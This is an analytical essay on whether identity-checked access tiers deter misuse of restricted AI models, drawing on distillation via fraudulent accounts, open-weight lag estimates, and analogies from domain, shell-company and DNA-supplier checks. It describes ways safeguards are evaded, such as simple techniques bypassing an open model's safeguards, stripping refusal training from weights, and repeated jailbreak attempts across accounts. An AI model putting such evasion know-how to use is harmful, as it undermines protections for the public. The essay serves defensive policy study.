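According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran a much larger operation, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

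Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it also uses these accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check most of this. Still, it is fairly safe to conclude that large networks of false accounts exist, since Anthropic would gain little by exaggerating how many of them got past its checks.

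Anthropic also reported that people most often set up fraudulent accounts by exploiting its educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up schemes. It responded by tightening verification for all three. Impostors were therefore posing as security researchers before Anthropic built its current tiers around that profession.

### Why copying a model differs from an attack

The three companies were distilling a model, not trying to break into anything. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it with Claude.

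Distillation takes a huge number of answers, whereas a criminal who wants one working exploit might need only a few hundred exchanges on a single account. The 24,000 accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, which would be normal for a keen programmer. Anthropic could recognise the copying because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same requests, shared payment methods and kept to similar schedules, a pattern that a lone attacker doesn't leave.

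Closing accounts also disrupts copying spread across many accounts less than it disrupts an attacker who has only one. If Anthropic had found and closed 1,000 of the 24,000 accounts, about 96% of the copying could have continued. An attacker whose only account was closed would have had to stop and find another.

The biggest difference is that an attacker who misuses a model harms particular victims, while a developer that copies one can pass its abilities on to any number of people who never deal with the original company. Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. If the developer publishes the new model's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

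The three companies copied abilities that Anthropic sold to the public, such as coding and using software tools. Copying a restricted model should be harder, because it has fewer users and a customer who made millions of requests would stand out. Still, a tiered access programme needs to watch for both kinds of misuse, and an identity check does little to show whether an account belongs to a larger network.

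### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are probably the most important substitute for a restricted model, because people can use them without applying for access. Forum members found the open-weight models they tried slow, demanding to run and much worse than the mainstream ones, but the best open-weight models have since become much better.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and proprietary models by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding the first publicly available proprietary model to reach it. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a version of Claude that was 64 days old when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because it increases by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight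 model.

Open-weight models may trail the frontier by a different margin in hacking than in general ability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of computer security skills from the research group Epoch AI and found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, was six to seven months behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), used tests from the summer to estimate the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

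AISI's tests included a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. On 70 shorter tasks, it did about as well as models four months older. The networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how open-weight or closed models would do against a well-protected company.

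The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a wider gap on those with private questions, possibly because developers tune their models to public tests. If so, public scores make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

| Source | What was compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months |
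| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Computer security, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Computer security, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

For tiered access, the relevant gap starts when approved users get a restricted model, which may be well before the public gets anything as good. Raschka's three-month figure leaves out this head start, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

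The best-documented case is Mythos Preview, which organisations given access in April 2026 used to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, could also build complete exploits without human help. Restricting access to Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders a lead of four or five months over anyone relying on open-weight models.

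Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Safeguards also hardly interfered with AISI's tests of earlier open-weight models. AISI adds that people with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

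### How long a restriction matters

If an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one after 200 days, which is roughly Barry's estimate, a criminal refused on the first day waits 200 days for something equally good, while one refused on day 150 waits only 50. If criminals apply at a steady rate throughout the first year, about 45% of them apply after day 200, when an equally good open-weight model is already available. The average delay for all the year's applicants is 55 days.

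This applies to one model, and companies keep releasing better ones. A provider that always restricts its newest model keeps criminals a few months behind the frontier. That delay helps organizations that patch their software promptly. It does much less for a hospital that hasn't updated its software for a year, because an attacker doesn't need the newest model to break in.

The lag may be longer for someone who wants to run a model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. But people can also rent computing power, and cost is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with closed models of similar ability.

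Government controls do little to restrict open-weight models, which criminals can use in place of closed ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones yet. Restricting open-weight models would also hinder defenders who use them. The AI company Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

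### Why biology may be different

None of these estimates measures how far open-weight models trail in biology, and AISI warns against extending its results beyond computer security. The gap could be longer in biology. A developer can test automatically whether an exploit works and train a model on thousands of attempts, whereas laboratory experiments are slow and expensive. Developers could also choose to leave the most dangerous biological material out of the training data.

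A substitute model may also be less useful to a would-be attacker in biology. A hacker with a working exploit and a list of vulnerable computers has most of what an attack requires, but someone with a correct answer about a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. An open-weight model could match a restricted one on written questions without being as helpful with laboratory work.

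But a head start of a few months helps defenders much less when the weakness is people's lack of immunity. A restriction on biological knowledge would have to last for years to give them a comparable advantage, and a single open-weight release could permanently undo the restriction.

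## Whether identity checks would deter misuse

Open-weight models limit what an identity check can achieve. Within that limit, a check's effect depends on how many people it discourages from applying, how many applicants it rejects, and how the people it admits use the model.

An identity check deters someone who wants to misuse a model if it makes them decide not to try, and blocks them if they try but can't get access. If someone gets in and does harm, the company's records may help the police trace them. Some of those deterred or blocked will find similar help elsewhere, which is called displacement.

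An AI company can observe only part of an identity check's effect on misuse. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a restricted model. Fifty never apply because they don't want to show a passport, the company refuses 30, and 20 get in. The company has a record of the 30 it refused, but may not be able to tell them from honest applicants with faulty documents. If 60 of the 80 people without access find an equally useful alternative, the check has stopped only 20 people from getting the help they wanted.

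### The attacker's calculation

Whether a check deters someone depends on what they expect to gain and lose. In a simple version, misuse pays when

n × v > c + q × S.

Here *v* is how much more one use of the model is worth to the attacker than their next-best tool, and *n* is the number of uses before the company closes the account. *c* is what the attacker spends to get access, counting time and forged documents. *q* is the chance that somebody identifies the attacker, and *S* is the penalty that would follow.

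In an example with invented numbers, a criminal pays $1,000 for access to a restricted model and uses it to write exploits. Each use earns $500 more than an open-weight model would, and the company closes the account after 40 uses. The criminal puts the chance of being caught at 2% and considers the punishment as bad as losing $200,000, which adds $4,000 to the expected cost.

| Situation | Gain (n × v) | Expected cost (c + q × S) | Result for the criminal |
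|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | $1,000 + $4,000 | Gains $15,000 |
| Access costs five times as much | $20,000 | $5,000 + $4,000 | Gains $11,000 |
| Account closes after 8 uses | $4,000 | $1,000 + $4,000 | Loses $1,000 |
| Account closes after 8 uses, but the criminal spends another $1,000 on a false identity | $4,000 | $2,000 + almost nothing | Gains $2,000 |

To deter this criminal with the entry check alone, the company would have to raise the cost of access above $16,000, and honest applicants would probably bear much of the extra burden. Closing the account five times as quickly would also deter the criminal. But a convincing false identity brings *q* close to zero, because the trail leads to somebody else. The company would then have to close the account after three uses.

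Monitoring can't replace the entry check, though. If accounts were free and anonymous, the criminal could open five, use each one eight times, and get 40 uses. Closing an account quickly matters only if the next one costs something. An entry check that impostors often fail raises that cost, since a criminal who succeeds one time in five has to pay for an average of five applications for each account.

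If the criminal needs just one exploit, monitoring helps only when it stops the first request. Because *q* is the risk as the attacker sees it, a company that is very good at tracing people will deter nobody until attackers hear about it.

### Which attackers would a check deter?

Lohn divides attackers into states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists, thrill seekers and insiders. The calculation comes out very differently for each of them.

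Thrill seekers hack out of curiosity or for fun, mostly with tools that other people have published. These novices gain little from a restricted model and have ordinary lives to lose if caught, so almost any identity check should deter them. Deterring them probably prevents less harm than deterring any other group, at least while they lack the skill to use a model's output. That could change as models do more of the work themselves.

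A profit-seeking criminal makes much the same calculation as in the example. They compare prices, may be able to buy an account that someone else has verified, and have little to fear from the law if their own government protects them. The company's best chance is therefore to make each account useful for only a short time.

A state group can get past an entry check more easily than anyone else. Its government can issue a genuine passport in a false name, and the group can set up a real company and wait a year, much as the FBI waited on DarkMarket. If caught, it faces at most a diplomatic penalty. But Lohn thinks states already have some of the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world, so a state may gain less from the model than a criminal would.

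*Superintelligence Strategy* makes a similar concession about the theft of model weights. It recommends enough security to stop well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but considers stopping a superpower implausible. Since a user account is easier to get than the weights, it seems at least as reasonable to concede that identity checks would not stop a superpower.

An ideologically driven attacker may not care about money, and one who expects to die in the attack won't fear prison. Such a person still has reason to fear being identified beforehand, because that could stop the plot. Blocking access probably matters more here than deterrence. Lohn describes terrorist groups as historically low in technical ability, so many would struggle to show the certificates and past work that Anthropic asks of a testing firm, though it may take only one success to do enormous harm.

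A vetted insider, such as an employee of an approved testing firm, has already passed the check. The company knows who they are, and they could lose their career and their freedom if caught. Suppose an employee values their career and freedom at $1 million. If they expect a 20% chance of getting caught, a bribe has to exceed $200,000 to be worth taking, but at 1% it only has to exceed $10,000. Knowing the employee's identity is therefore a strong deterrent only if the company can tell misuse from the employee's normal work, which consists of attacking networks. Lohn also counts well-meaning people who make damaging mistakes as insider threats, and a penalty does little to deter them.

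### Spammers leave .cn for .ru

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many people an identity check has deterred from misusing an AI model. Other industries have checked their customers for much longer, and internet addresses are one of the better-documented cases.

Spammers need a constant supply of new web addresses because filters soon block the old ones. In 2007 and 2008 they could get addresses ending in .cn, China's national domain, for one yuan each (10 to 15 US cents) with very little paperwork. On 14 December 2009 the Chinese registry, CNNIC, began requiring and validating paper documents. It also restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign sellers. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, or about $10.

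Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, tracked what spammers did next. They collected the addresses that appeared in three spam feeds between November 2009 and March 2010 and looked up the registration dates of a random sample of 1,000. New spam registrations under .cn nearly disappeared within days. From mid-January, spammers were registering about as many addresses under Russia's .ru as they previously had under .cn.

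The spammers also seem to have had a stockpile of .cn addresses, because they kept using old ones for six weeks after the change. The new rules worked very well for .cn, but the total volume of spam stayed the same.

It isn't clear how much of the drop the identity check caused, since the price rose about 70-fold at the same time. Liu and colleagues take the case as evidence that spammers are sensitive to price. Much of the drop also came before CNNIC announced the change, so some spammers may have known about it in advance.

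Russia soon introduced its own check. From 1 April 2010, applicants for a .ru address had to provide a copy of a passport or company registration papers, according to Krebs on Security (2010). eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules* reports that a third of the different addresses the security company M86 saw in spam one August were under .ru. If this was August 2010, as seems likely, spammers were still using .ru addresses after four months of passport checks. Copies of passports are easy to fake or steal, and some of the addresses may again have come from a stockpile.

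The Chinese rules presumably also kept some honest individuals from registering at first. CENTR's *Evolution of .CN Registrations* describes a sharp fall in abuse, but also a fall in total registrations to below four million. It attributes most of the loss to illicit addresses. Registrations began to recover in 2011, helped by a change that let individuals register with personal identity documents, not just company ones.

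### Closing accounts after the fact

Liu and colleagues also studied an attempt to remove abusive customers after they had registered. In September 2010 eNom, one of the largest sellers of web addresses, agreed to work with LegitScript, a company that identifies illegal online pharmacies. The researchers found 1,223 pharmacy sites registered through eNom among the addresses advertised in spam that autumn. By the end of January eNom had suspended 825 of them, or 67%, and the owners had moved another 151 to other sellers.

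Liu and colleagues think the suspensions caused spammers real losses, unlike the Chinese rules, which left existing addresses working. But most suspensions came on 22 December, more than seven weeks after the researchers finished collecting these addresses from spam. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which spammers used an address for less than six days on average. If these pharmacies were similar, the spammers had already earned most of what they would from these addresses.

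An AI company faces the same problem when it tries to lower *n*. If a criminal needs an account for two days and the company reviews suspicious accounts once a week, the review will usually come too late. The number of suppliers that take part also matters. Only 9% of the 14,286 pharmacy addresses that Liu and colleagues identified were registered with eNom, so even a perfect response from eNom would not have affected the other 91%.

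### Denmark's more thorough check

An identity check on Danish web addresses seems to have worked better. In November 2017 the registry for .dk began to require Danish customers to prove who they were with NemID, a national electronic identity. Foreigners didn't have NemID, so the registry scored them for risk. According to DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018), a presentation by the organisation responsible for .dk, customers with no sign of risk got their address at once. Low-risk customers also got theirs at once but had to document their identity within 30 days, while high-risk customers had to do so before they could use the address.

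DIFO was worried about scam shops, which sell counterfeit goods or collect card details. Its *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* gives figures from an analysis that an outside company did for DIFO. In November 2017 there were 3,075 suspected scam shops, or 6.73% of all active web shops under .dk. By the end of March 2018 the number had fallen by 85% to 475, or 1.03% of active shops.

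Some of this was blocking. DIFO says it removed 3,816 addresses in total because of missing identity documents. A footnote mentions only four cases of inadequate documents, so most of these customers seem to have given up without trying to fake any. The figures would not include fakes that got through, and they don't include the scammers whom the check deterred from applying under the new rules.

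These figures come from the registry itself and have no comparison group, and Danish police had also been seizing scam shops through the courts. Still, the fall was large and quick, and it seems to have lasted. The registry, now called Punktum dk, no longer considers fraudulent shops a significant problem under .dk.

How much the check helped Danish shoppers is less clear. In a more recent newsletter, Punktum dk reports that only seven of more than 3,500 addresses on Danish blocking lists ended in .dk. The people behind the other addresses evidently manage without a .dk address, though there is no earlier figure to show how many moved because of the check. Those who did move may earn less, because shoppers in Denmark are probably more suspicious of an unfamiliar ending than of .dk. Spammers lost nothing comparable by moving from .cn to .ru, because hardly anybody who clicks on a spam link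 cares how the address ends.

A larger study, conducted for ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, compared sellers of web addresses. It analyzed more than 29,000 addresses, half of them used for phishing, according to CADE's *ICANN’s new study examines attacker preferences in domain registration*. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) lists checks at registration, including identity verification, among the measures associated with less abuse. Letting customers register addresses automatically through software was associated with a 401% increase in malicious registrations.

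ICANN's summary suggests reserving automatic registration for vetted customers, as some sellers already do. This is close to tiered access, since anyone can still buy an address but only known customers can buy thousands at once. However, comparing sellers can't show whether these restrictions prevent abuse or send it to a competitor. According to CircleID's *Cybercriminals Are Driving Significant Domain Name Market Demand*, five sellers accounted for half of the addresses created in 2025 that later appeared on blocklists. At one seller, nearly 88% of new registrations ended up on blocklists.

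### Buying an untraceable company

A shell company has no real business of its own but can hold a bank account or own property. Criminals hide behind such companies, so international rules require that the authorities be able to find the real owner. In practice this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask their customers for identification.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that sell shell companies check their customers' identity. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 requests to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any. In the mainly non-American part of the experiment, a customer would have had to write to about 12 firms, on average, to get an offer of an untraceable company. Each request takes a few minutes to write, so *c* was very low.

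The researchers varied the requests at random to find out what made firms more careful. When a request came from a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who claimed to work for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia, firms offered their services without identification 5.4% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary consultant from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. The suspicious customer would therefore have needed to send about 18 emails rather than 12 to get such an offer, which is little extra effort.

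Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the message mentioned legal penalties. Offering to pay extra for confidentiality reduced the share of firms that asked for certified documents from 18.9% to 14.2%. But it also reduced the share that asked for nothing, from 8.7% to 6.0%, so some firms probably found the offer suspicious.

Governments tightened the rules over the following decade, and researchers sent about 5,400 more requests in a second round in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the two rounds. The share of requests that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%. The rounds used different lists of firms, so this doesn't prove that things got worse, but it is hard to see any improvement. In 2021, the president of the body that sets these rules complained that most banks and companies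 take a "tick-box approach", checking forms instead of thinking about the real risks.

The experiment measured blocking, not deterrence, and some real criminals may be too nervous to write to a firm that might report them. Results also varied widely by place. In the first round, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 firms in offshore centres but only about ten in rich countries. Firms in several countries that regulated the industry had nearly perfect records, according to Findley and colleagues, so identity rules can work if somebody enforces them.

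An attacker who wants a frontier model also has far fewer places to apply than someone who wants a shell company. Suppose each supplier wrongly accepts 8.7% of impostors, and their decisions are independent. An impostor who tries three suppliers has a 24% chance of being accepted by at least one, compared with 93% for one who tries 30. Having so few suppliers is an advantage for AI companies, as long as those with the best models all take their checks seriously.

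### Test orders for virus fragments

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem even closer to that of AI providers, because they sell a dual-use product to researchers and a mistake could harm people worldwide. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had his team order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 of these companies, with the FBI's approval. Esvelt (2024) reported in Senate testimony that 36 of them shipped DNA.

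The customer who ordered the DNA fragments should have looked suspicious, because they used a pseudonym, gave a false employer and had no connection to influenza research. According to Quillette's *AI and the Bioweapon Threat* (2026), the organisation named on the orders did no laboratory work, the delivery address had no laboratory, and only one company noticed a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Esvelt says in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that even companies that check orders for dangerous sequences supplied the fragments.

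This is strong evidence that the industry's precautions were weak, but not that a serious identity check would fail. A supplier that had phoned the supposed employer would probably have discovered the deception. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* describes a more recent test in which a short piece of the Ebola virus's genome was sent to a shared office and nobody asked any questions.

A US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that the requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. Esvelt welcomed the policy but pointed out that it covers only federally funded researchers. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on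 Congress to close this gap. Until Congress does, the policy will protect the public mainly if suppliers choose to check all their customers the same way.

Another approach is to keep attackers unsure which suppliers are careless. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets two goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and it should be hard for an attacker to work out which of the others might let an order through.

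The second goal makes the first much more useful. If 80% of suppliers check customers and report suspicious ones, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has an 80% chance of picking one that does. An attacker with a list of the careless suppliers can avoid that risk, as buyers of spam addresses seem to do. AI companies can't hide whether they have an identity check, but they can keep secret what makes their monitoring systems flag an account.

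### The case for tiers

The best argument for identity-checked tiers is that they make a company's other defences harder to defeat through repeated attempts. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that some AI systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded. If a company closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attacker who needs 20,000 attempts must use 1,000 accounts. Opening that many is possible when each requires only an email address, but much harder when each requires a different passport and a matching face.

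Identity checks could work by blocking attackers, although *Superintelligence Strategy* presents them as a deterrent. Blocking doesn't require anyone to catch or prosecute the attacker, so it could also work against criminals in countries that protect them. Evidence from other industries gives the idea some support. In Denmark, most customers who failed to document their identity when required seem to have simply left, and phishing gangs evidently value being able to register addresses in bulk.

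The argument has two weaknesses. An attacker may be able to practise on a public or open-weight model and use the restricted one only when the method works. The company also relaxes the safeguards for approved users, so an impostor in a high tier doesn't need thousands of attempts. The argument is therefore strongest for checks on ordinary accounts and weaker for the tiers that give access to the most dangerous capabilities. In those tiers, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on whom the company lets in and how closely it watches them.

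For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* combines access restrictions with training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what users do, and restricting those who often set off the monitors. If an identity check were the only safeguard, a single failure would be enough to allow misuse.

Tiered access can also be useful without deterring anyone. A check that stops only half of the impostors still lets the company give verified defenders extra help while withholding it from the impostors it stops. This doesn't justify every tier, since the impostors who get through may be the most dangerous ones, but a check can be worthwhile without being very good.

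### The case against

The most serious objection to identity checks is that they discourage novices and inconvenience honest researchers, while states pass them and professional criminals buy false identities or go elsewhere. The .cn case fits this objection well, since the spammers moved within weeks and their victims gained nothing.

The objection is largely right about states. It is less convincing about other attackers, many of whom are more capable than a bored teenager but less capable than an intelligence service. A small gang may be able to run a fraud but not to invent a year of business records, and it goes without the model while it tries. Displacement also hinders attackers more when the substitute is worse. A .ru address worked just as well for spam as a .cn one, but the best open-weight models are still some months behind frontier models in computer security. As they catch up,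 *v* approaches zero and a check has less to protect.

Critics can also argue from *Global Shell Games* that companies will check identities only superficially. Governments had pushed the anti-money-laundering rules for decades, and many firms still ignored them. AI companies are under much less pressure to check well.

As a partial answer, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a presumption that developers are partly responsible when somebody uses their systems to cause major harm. That would give companies a financial reason to care whether their checks work. The presumption would be hard to apply when nobody can tell which model an attacker used, and a company might respond by refusing access to anyone slightly unusual.

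Regular testing would give a more direct answer. Google DeepMind already recommends having a team try to defeat a model's safeguards. The team should know exactly how the safeguards work, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. A company could test its identity checks similarly by hiring people to apply with invented firms and borrowed credentials, as Esvelt's team did with DNA suppliers. This would show how many impostors get through, but not how many people the check deters from applying.

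Finally, one careless provider with an equally good model could make everyone else's checks ineffective, just as a few sellers of web addresses attract much of the abuse. Lohn expects that some users would turn to hosts in rival countries or to companies with more permissive policies, but thinks rival governments might still agree to keep terrorists out, since neither side gains from helping them. Such an agreement would be especially useful because penalties deter terrorists less than other attackers, so stopping them depends more on every provider turning them away.
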